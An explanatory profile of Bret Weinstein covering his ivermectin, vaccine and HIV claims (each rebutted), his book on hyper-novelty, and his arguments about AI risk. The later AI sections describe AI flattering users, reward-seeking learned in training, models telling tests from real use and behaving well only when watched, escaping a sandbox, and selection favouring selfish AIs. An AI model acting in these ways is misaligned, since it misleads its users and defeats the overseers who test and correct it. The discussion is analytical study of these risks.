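Weinstein did correct one claim, that a study had shown an ivermectin protocol to be 100 per cent effective at preventing COVID-19. On an August 2021 livestream he acknowledged that the participants had also taken carrageenan, a seaweed extract, and said that "no weight should be given to the study at all". But in September 2024, after the trials, he and Heying were still calling ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine the best drugs against the virus, according to the McGill profile.

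### The vaccines

COVID-19 vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines do this by giving the body's cells temporary instructions for making the protein. In 2021 Weinstein said that this protein was "very dangerous" and "cytotoxic", or poisonous to cells. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact and Reuters found no evidence that the vaccines' spike protein was toxic. Some laboratory studies had linked the protein to damage, but those studies involved infection or doses of purified protein. The two vaccines cause cells to make an altered version, most of which stays attached to those cells.

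The vaccines do have rare serious side effects. In a 2024 study of 99 million vaccinated people in eight countries, Faksova and colleagues confirmed links between the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and between the AstraZeneca vaccine and a rare type of blood clot in the brain. In the United States, Oster and colleagues found the highest rate of myocarditis among boys aged 16 and 17, at about 106 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine. These findings justified warnings and a debate about dosing for young men, but they don't support the claim that the vaccines make the body produce a generally poisonous protein. Such a protein should have caused harm on a far larger scale.

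Weinstein told the newspaper Haaretz that he supported vaccines in general and thought the mRNA type had promise despite "some clear design flaws". His argument about laboratory mice had already made him doubt drug safety tests, and he trusted ivermectin because people had taken it for so long. His suspicions had gone much further by the time of the McGill profile, which says he alleged that the Democratic Party had required soldiers to take the vaccine in order to kill them. He attributes many events to "Goliath", his name for hidden powers that he believes conspire against the public and him. The profile calls his method confirmation bias because he discards explanations that don't fit his suspicions and treats whatever remains as established.

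### YouTube and the case about suppression

In 2021, YouTube cut off advertising revenue to the couple's channels over their claims about ivermectin. They moved their next broadcasts to Odysee, a rival video platform, but DarkHorse remained on YouTube.

Weinstein argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that YouTube treated the advice of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control as scientific truth, although these agencies simplify what they tell the public. They have a reason to simplify. Once most people are immune, an individual can avoid the small risk of a vaccine and still benefit from everyone else's immunity, but if too many people do this, the disease returns. Weinstein thought that allowing agencies to simplify for this purpose would end up serving drug companies. The companies were protected from liability for their vaccines, and emergency authorisation required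 that there be no adequate alternative, so a cheap drug that worked would have threatened their business.

The incentive he described was real, but it is not evidence that anyone acted on it. US regulators approved the antiviral remdesivir in October 2020 and still authorised the first vaccines that December, though a proven preventive would have been a closer alternative to a vaccine. The US government also paid for ACTIV-6, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide a drug that worked.

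Weinstein's argument for free speech does not depend on whether ivermectin works. He told Fridman that most fringe ideas are nonsense, but that the few good ones look the same at first, so a platform that removes the fringe also removes the source of progress. He would have allowed nearly everything legal on YouTube, apart from personal attacks such as publishing private details. He accepted that this would cause harm and that he couldn't prove the benefits would be greater. He also pointed out that experts had dismissed the idea that the virus escaped from a laboratory and later had to take it seriously. That is a good reason for platforms to be cautious about enforcing official opinion, though it isn't evidence that ivermectin works.

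### HIV and AIDS

On Rogan's podcast in February 2024, Weinstein called the evidence that HIV does not cause AIDS "surprisingly compelling". He said some people with AIDS did not have the virus, and agreed with Rogan that the inhaled recreational drugs known as "poppers" were an important factor in the disease. The American Foundation for AIDS Research responded that untreated HIV causes AIDS and that the two men "do their listeners a disservice".

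In *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, Smith (2024) traces most such claims to the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, who argued from 1987 that HIV was a harmless passenger virus and later blamed AIDS on drug use. HIV has since caused disease in laboratory workers and dental patients infected by accident, which recreational drugs can't explain. Treatments that target HIV have also raised infected people's life expectancy almost to that of everyone else.

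In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki took Duesberg's side seriously and his government delayed HIV treatment. Smith cites an estimate that the delay led to 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV. She adds that researchers know little about how far denial now spreads or how often it keeps people from treatment, so nobody can say what effect the Rogan episode had.

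### Politics

Weinstein called himself a liberal, a progressive or a left-libertarian between 2017 and 2021. His Unity 2020 plan was for one figure from each major party to run together and govern as a team, but no such ticket reached the presidential ballot. In 2024 he supported Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and, after Kennedy withdrew, campaigned for Donald Trump. That September, Rescue the Republic, a group he had co-founded, held a rally in Washington with Kennedy, Peterson and Kory on the programme. Kennedy became Trump's health secretary in February 2025 and in August cancelled 22 federal projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which Weinstein had argued against.

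### Hyper-novelty

The couple's book, *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century*, came out on September 14, 2021, a few months after the ivermectin broadcasts. In it, Heying and Weinstein (2021) argue that the modern world changes too fast for human biology and culture to adapt, a condition they call hyper-novelty.

They regard humans as unusually good at coping with change, so the problem is its speed. Most species are adapted to one niche, or way of life, but humans can switch niches, living by fishing on one coast and by hunting inland. Culture supplies habits that work without much thought while conditions are stable. When conditions change, people use conscious thought and discussion to find something new, and a solution that works becomes a habit. In a hyper-novel world, habits go out of date before the next generation can use them.

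The book opens with a story that Heying retells in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 141*. As graduate students in Costa Rica, she and Weinstein were crossing a bridge on their way to swim when a local man told them, with growing urgency, that it had rained in the mountains. They saw no reason to care until he pointed at the river, which was rising as they watched and soon became a flash flood. Modern travel had taken them to a place whose dangers they did not know, and their education had given them false confidence.

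The Publishers Weekly review lists junk food, casual sex and overprotected children among the book's other examples. Sugar is the most convincing, because a strong appetite for it was useful when it was scarce but is harmful now that it is everywhere. Others are speculative, such as Heying's suggestion to Rutt that children who watch human figures on screens may learn not to expect a response, and that this might explain some of the rise in autism diagnoses. Broader diagnostic criteria and greater awareness account for much of that rise, and autism is strongly heritable. New technology has also removed old dangers. Rutt pointed out that in 1700 about half of all children died before the age of five.

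### The Omega principle

Heying and Weinstein presume that a trait is an adaptation, meaning that selection favoured it for some benefit, if it is complex, uses a lot of resources and has lasted a long time. Selection should have removed a trait that used those resources without any benefit.

Heying and Weinstein extend the test to culture through what they call the Omega principle. What I Just Read's *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century* (2021), a set of chapter notes on a book blog, lists its two parts. The first is that "epigenetic" regulators such as culture are more flexible than genes and can adapt faster. The second is that these regulators evolve to serve the genes. Molecular biologists usually use "epigenetic" for chemical changes that affect how cells read DNA, but Heying and Weinstein use it for anything beyond the genes that shapes how an organism develops and behaves.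 They conclude that if a tradition such as a religion takes a lot of time or resources and a lineage has kept it for thousands of years, it is probably adaptive, even if its followers are wrong about why it works.

The second part is harder to defend. People pass genes only to their descendants, but they also pass customs to neighbours, converts and conquered peoples. A custom can therefore last because it spreads easily, even if it doesn't help the families that keep it survive. An adaptive custom may also be cruel. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China and may have improved women's chances of marriage, but it did them great harm. Heying and Weinstein warn against inferring that something is good because it is natural, so a tradition's age is only a reason to look for its function, and people still have to decide whether that function is worth keeping.

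The economist Arnold Kling, in *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*, objects that they apply the test selectively. By that test, they should presume that markets, which are also costly and very old, do something useful, yet nearly every mention of markets in the book is hostile. A favourable review from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research uses the same reasoning to defend markets against central planners. Two free-market readers could accept the principle and reach a conclusion that its inventors resist, which suggests that the principle's results depend heavily on who chooses the examples.

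### The appendix and the case for caution

The book applies the test to the appendix, which doctors long described as useless. The appendix is complex, because it contains immune tissue and harbours gut bacteria; costly, because it can become inflamed and kill its owner; and old, since other apes have one. It is therefore presumed to have a function, and Heying and Weinstein suggest that "vestigial" should mean only that nobody yet knows what an organ does.

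The appendix probably shelters helpful bacteria that can repopulate the gut after severe diarrhoea. Where clean water has made such illness rare, people gain little from this but still risk appendicitis. The book also argues that very clean surroundings leave the immune system poorly trained, which could make inflammation more common. An organ that was useful for most of human history may thus have become mainly a danger because the environment changed. People in rich countries can live well without an appendix even if this explanation is right. A better test would compare how people with and without one recover from cholera or similar diseases.

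The practical advice is limited but sensible. A surgeon should not remove a healthy appendix just because its purpose is unknown, but should remove an inflamed one because it is a known and immediate danger. Heying and Weinstein use the term "precautionary principle" for the general rule of being careful when the risk of an action is high or unknown. They call the opposite mistake the Sucker's Folly, in which a concentrated short-term benefit hides a larger harm later.

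Their own decisions in 2021 show how much the rule depends on what is being compared. Caution seemed to favour ivermectin over a new type of vaccine with unknown long-term risks, but Weinstein had admitted that taking ivermectin every week was also new. The virus was new too, and the death figures already showed its dangers. Unvaccinated people were likely to catch it sooner or later, so going without the vaccine did not let them avoid something new.

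### How readers received the book

The book entered the New York Times lists of October 3, 2021, at number three for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number four for hardcover nonfiction. A dagger beside the hardcover entry indicated that some retailers had reported bulk orders. It does not show who placed the orders, how many copies they involved, or whether the book would have made the list without them. Heying and Weinstein say on the book's website that it is available in 14 languages.

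The psychologist Stuart Ritchie reviewed the book in the Guardian under a headline that called it self-help laced with pseudoscience. He wrote that the authors "lazily repeat false information from other pop-science books" and complained of a know-it-all tone. What I Just Read supports the first charge by pointing out that the chapter on sleep relies on Matthew Walker's *Why We Sleep*, although a detailed list of that book's errors was already available. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, by contrast, praised the authors' intellectual humility in an endorsement. AIER particularly liked the practical advice, such as letting children take risks and judging people by their actions rather than their words.

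Koppelman (2021) and her co-author Leo Blakeslee reviewed the book in the Portland newspaper Willamette Week. They thought it handled basic biology well but faltered on politics. Koppelman disclosed that she had been the couple's colleague at Evergreen. They opened their review with social Darwinism and eugenics, earlier attempts to run society on evolutionary lines. Heying rejected that association on The Jim Rutt Show. She said that social Darwinism was not Darwinism, and that much of the hostility to evolutionary explanations of human behaviour was a reaction to people who had misused them.

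## How artificial intelligence became one of his topics

Weinstein has published no research on artificial intelligence (AI). He came to the subject through his criticism of hyper-novelty, because AI changes daily life so quickly. In podcasts and talks, he argues about it mainly from evolutionary biology and relies more on examples than on data.

### From a 2015 essay to a regular subject

Weinstein says he wrote an essay in about 2015 predicting that AI would grow out of teaching computers to translate between languages. He recalled it in DarkHorse Podcast's *What AI Will Do to Humanity*, a conversation with the author and software developer Forrest Maready, and said he had been "in the ballpark". He was closer than that, because when Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), they tested it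 mainly on translation.

AI became a regular subject for him much later. By August 2024 he had given a long interview to Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO. Summify's machine-made summary of the interview, *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out*, lists five threats from AI among his warnings, alongside solar storms and failing institutions. He discussed AI with Joe Rogan on February 6, 2025. According to another summary, Shortform's *#2269*, he doubted that regulation could manage the competition between AI developers.

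Bartlett brought Weinstein back on May 12, 2025, for The Diary Of A CEO's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE*. His opponents were Amjad Masad, who runs the programming company Replit, and the entrepreneur Daniel Priestley. In an email reposted in the forum thread *In-Depth Discussions About AI* (2025), Priestley described Weinstein as an evolutionary biologist "with serious concerns". No AI researcher appears to have published a direct reply to Weinstein's arguments.

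The conversation with Maready came after that debate and is the fullest account of Weinstein's views in his own words. In December 2025 he gave a talk about how humans will fare after AI, announced as Liberty Forum's *Crossing the Event Horizon* (2025). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nobody outside can see. Weinstein had already used this metaphor with Maready to argue that nobody is an expert on what comes next, including the people who programmed AI.

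He told Maready that AI poses five hazards. It might turn hostile and try to replace people, which he thinks is possible but unlikely. It might also cause a disaster by following a careless instruction, which he tends to discount but does not rule out. For example, a powerful AI told to end suffering might kill everything that can suffer, as the only sure way to do it. He thinks the other three are guaranteed on the present path: AI will strengthen bad people more than good ones, destroy people's ability to tell what is true, and wreck the economy by replacing nearly every worker.

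### Complicated and complex

Weinstein often distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. The distinction also appears in Speak's *#2269*, a summary of the Rogan episode, and Podcasts Distilled's *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* (2025), a summary of the debate. An airliner is complicated because it has many parts, but engineers can predict how they will work together. A forest is complex because its inhabitants keep responding to one another, with results that nobody could predict from a list of species. Weinstein argues that AI is the first truly complex system in computing, and that its behaviour will therefore surprise even its makers.

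He is largely right about language models. Programmers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in every situation. Some things about a model are still predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing power increase.

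Complexity is also a reason for Weinstein to be less certain. He told Maready that he could not say what pornography tailored by AI would do to adolescents, "but I can tell you it will be a disaster". Evolutionary biology partly supports this reasoning, because a random change to a well-adapted organism is much more likely to harm it than to help. But people do not adopt technology at random, and they can drop or alter what harms them. Weinstein's favourite example of unforeseen consequences is birth control, which he credits with bringing women real equality and blames for driving civilisation mad. So even by his account, a disruptive technology can do a great deal of good. If AI is as unpredictable as he believes, there is reason to introduce it carefully, but he can't be certain that it will cause three catastrophes.

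### Does AI evolve?

Weinstein told DarkHorse Podcast listeners that AI's makers will understand it less and less as it evolves, and that the word "evolves" is "more than an analogy". *Are We Sleepwalking Toward a Transhuman Future?*, a column in American Thinker, reports that he went further with Rogan, comparing AI to a living system and suggesting it may be a new branch on the tree of life.

Natural selection can occur without life. It requires that individuals differ (variation), that copies or offspring resemble what they came from (inheritance), and that some variants leave more copies because of how they differ (differential reproduction).

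AI models clearly vary, since developers make many versions with different data, designs and training. They also inherit traits, since a copy is identical to the original and a customised version stays mostly like its parent. Inheritance is weaker when developers train a new generation from scratch, but they reuse code, data and methods, and the new model often learns from text that older models wrote. Models also reproduce at different rates, because companies run more copies of the ones customers like, build new products on them and retire the rest.

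All three conditions are therefore met, and Weinstein is right that AI evolves in a literal sense. But people choose which models to copy, so AI need not evolve as wild animals do. Suppose a variant makes up 1 per cent of all copies and spreads 10 per cent faster than its rivals in each round of copying. After ten rounds it will still be below 3 per cent, and it will take about 48 rounds to reach half. A developer who notices something wrong early on can withdraw it. A harmful trait lasts only if developers overlook it, customers want it, or competition makes it too expensive to remove.

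This is closer to breeding than to life in the wild. Weinstein recalled that Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, had once proposed the domestic dog as a model for what to expect from AI. Weinstein found the comparison too hopeful, but thought it worth asking what would make AI as good a partner as a dog.

According to his theory about laboratory mice, breeders wanted only large numbers of pups, but their breeding rule also produced mice with long telomeres and a tendency to develop tumours. AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and the automated graders used in training sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. A developer who rewards the answers people prefer can therefore unintentionally train a model to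 flatter its users.

### An earlier version of the argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already set out the evolutionary case in more detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He works through the same three conditions and explains why human choice may not protect us much. Companies and armies compete, so those that refuse to hand decisions to the most effective AI lose ground to those that do. Under enough pressure, developers have little choice about which models to spread.

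Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help their carriers spread at others' expense, whether or not the carriers intend it. Animals often cooperate because they are related or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts either reason would protect people, since AIs would be more like one another than like us, and we might have little to offer them. He recommends designing AI's motives carefully, limiting what it can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

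Hendrycks's argument depends on how strong the competition is and what it rewards. Customers also pay for obedience and reliability, so competition can favour models that follow instructions. Competition is most dangerous where deception is rewarded and hard to detect, or where the buyer gains from a model that harms someone else. Weinstein reaches a similar conclusion about competition, but Hendrycks makes clear which assumptions would have to fail for the danger to shrink.

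Selection can also work inside a single model during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Making training more varied without using more computing power may favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

In a simplified example, a developer divides 1,000 attempts equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants could earn a reward on all 1,000 attempts. The general habit therefore gets far more practice, even if the developer hoped to teach 100 separate skills.

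This supports Weinstein's broad claim that unwanted traits can spread without anyone choosing them. But training spreads behaviour that earns rewards, and a developer can change the rewards. Unwanted traits can spread this way even if a model has no drive to survive, so their spread gives little reason to expect the hostile AI that Weinstein considers unlikely.

### Hills and valleys

Weinstein also used evolution to predict what would be difficult for AI. Biologists picture possible designs as a landscape in which height stands for success. Selection pushes a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low peak if reaching a higher one would mean crossing a valley of worse designs. Weinstein prefers to imagine islands in permanent fog, because nobody can see where the next peak is or whether there is one.

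Weinstein told Maready that current AI was "the ultimate hill climber", meaning that it could quickly find improvements to ideas people already had but would struggle to abandon those ideas for something new. He argued that because AI learns from what people have written, it anticipates what they ought to think next. He expected heresy, in the sense of breaking with existing ideas, to be the last human ability that AI would match. Maready was less sure, because he thought a model that grasped the meaning of dissent might learn to dissent. Weinstein agreed that someone could build such a model.

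The prediction has not held up well. Developers also train AI on results, so it doesn't have to imitate people. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had practised against itself, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake, and it won the game. By 2026 AI systems had disproved mathematical conjectures that many specialists believed. Weinstein might reply that a valley is easier to cross when there is a clear test of success, which many human problems lack.

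### Bad people and the loss of truth

Weinstein thinks AI is hazardous in the hands of malicious people because it gives everyone more options, and bad people will use any of them while good people will use only those they can morally defend. He expects this imbalance to matter most in an economic collapse, when the usual rewards for honest work disappear and the most ruthless can profit by creating a need and then charging to meet it.

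Bad people have always had this advantage, yet they do not run every society. Honest people can trust one another, work together in large numbers and pay for police, and they can use AI too. Weinstein partly accepts this, since he said that bad people win when competition lacks a well-designed structure. The outcome then depends on laws and institutions, so it is hard to see why he also calls it guaranteed. The danger is greatest where one person can do enormous damage before anyone can respond.

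Weinstein calls the loss of truth a "Cartesian crisis", after the philosopher René Descartes, who resolved to doubt everything he could not establish for himself. He argues that once AI can make video indistinguishable from a recording, video will stop being evidence, and people may even remember events that never happened. They will also hear clever remarks from people who did not come up with them. He expects the result to be paralysis, because people who believe nothing can't act in their own interest.

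He thinks language makes the problem worse, because people talk to AI in their own language, which gives it direct access to how they think. He suspects that intelligent narcissists will be the first to fall for its flattery. He mentioned reports of users losing touch with reality, though he called them anecdotal.

It is less certain that people will become paralysed, because they may look for better evidence rather than give up on truth. Anyone has long been able to forge a letter, so people ask who sent it and whether someone else can confirm it. They can check video the same way, although this takes time and a false story can spread before they finish. Weinstein himself expects audiences to adapt by valuing what nobody can prepare with AI, such as a comedian's exchanges with the crowd, improvised jazz and unrehearsed argument.

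### Work, effort and meaning

Weinstein believes AI will be able to replace virtually every worker. He includes manual trades, because a humanoid robot can use buildings and tools designed for people, and could even crawl under a house to fix the plumbing.

Economists would object that AI would not necessarily take every job, even if it did everything better. Robots and computing power would be limited, so it would make sense to use them where their advantage was greatest and leave other work to people. But this does not guarantee anyone a decent wage, because an employer has little reason to pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that cost may keep falling.

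Besides his concern about money, Weinstein fears that AI will work like a drug that gives people the pleasure of achievement without the achievement. He worries especially about children, who need to learn things they would not choose to hear. He comes close to defining wisdom as delayed gratification, or giving up a pleasure now for something better later. Pain teaches people to avoid injury, and those born unable to feel it are often injured and die young.

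When Maready argued that technology works against human flourishing because it removes suffering, Weinstein pointed out that saving time on the dishes leaves more time for creative work. But he objects to removing suffering in general, which he said would rob life of meaning. His argument is persuasive for exercise or learning an instrument, but much suffering, such as the pain of a fatal illness, teaches people nothing they can use.

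Chess gives some reason for hope. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play because they enjoy the struggle. But few of them earn a living from it, so losing paid work could still cause great hardship even if people found other things worth doing.

One of Weinstein's worries is that AI will be used to copy the dead. He expects companies to build these copies from people's words, and thinks nothing will stop them. Children normally keep what is useful in their parents' teaching and discard the rest, which he considers an elegant answer to ageing and death. A copy of a dead parent could keep advising the children until they were 80, even though the parent had never known the world they lived in.

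### What he proposes

Weinstein's main proposal is to raise AI as parents raise a child. Developers would place it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it could learn that its well-being depends on ours, and would not release any AI that failed to learn this. He says the idea was also in the 2015 essay.

Developers already train models to behave well and test them before release, but a good test result is hard to interpret. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises it is in a sandbox might behave well only there. Weinstein admitted that AI might try to escape, like children slipping out of a playground.

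The lesson Weinstein wants to teach may also stop being true. Maready hoped that AI would limit itself, because it makes people less able to maintain the machines it depends on. Weinstein answered that humanlike robots could do the maintenance, so AI might reach its limit only after people were gone. But if robots can maintain the machines, AI no longer needs people, and a wise AI would know that.

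Enforcement is another problem. Weinstein argued that even if 99.999 per cent of people refused to make copies of the dead, the remaining few would be enough. The sandbox likewise fails if one capable developer ignores it. His plan therefore needs binding rules, but in a clip that opens Into the Impossible's *The Next Phase of Human Evolution (ft. Bret Weinstein)*, he says "none of it matters" about protection and regulation, because people have already opened Pandora's box.

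Weinstein uses AI mostly as a powerful search engine, and he never says please or thank you to it so that he does not start to think of it as a person. He doubts that avoiding it altogether would be wise, since people who use it gain so much power. Maready suggested that some communities should give up the internet and live roughly as people did in 1989, a plan he calls Amish 2.0. Weinstein, who had once wanted to open the couple's book with a chapter asking whether the Amish were right, called Maready's plan a rational gamble. But he warned that if AI is not self-limiting, the people who stayed away may be the least prepared for the world it creates.
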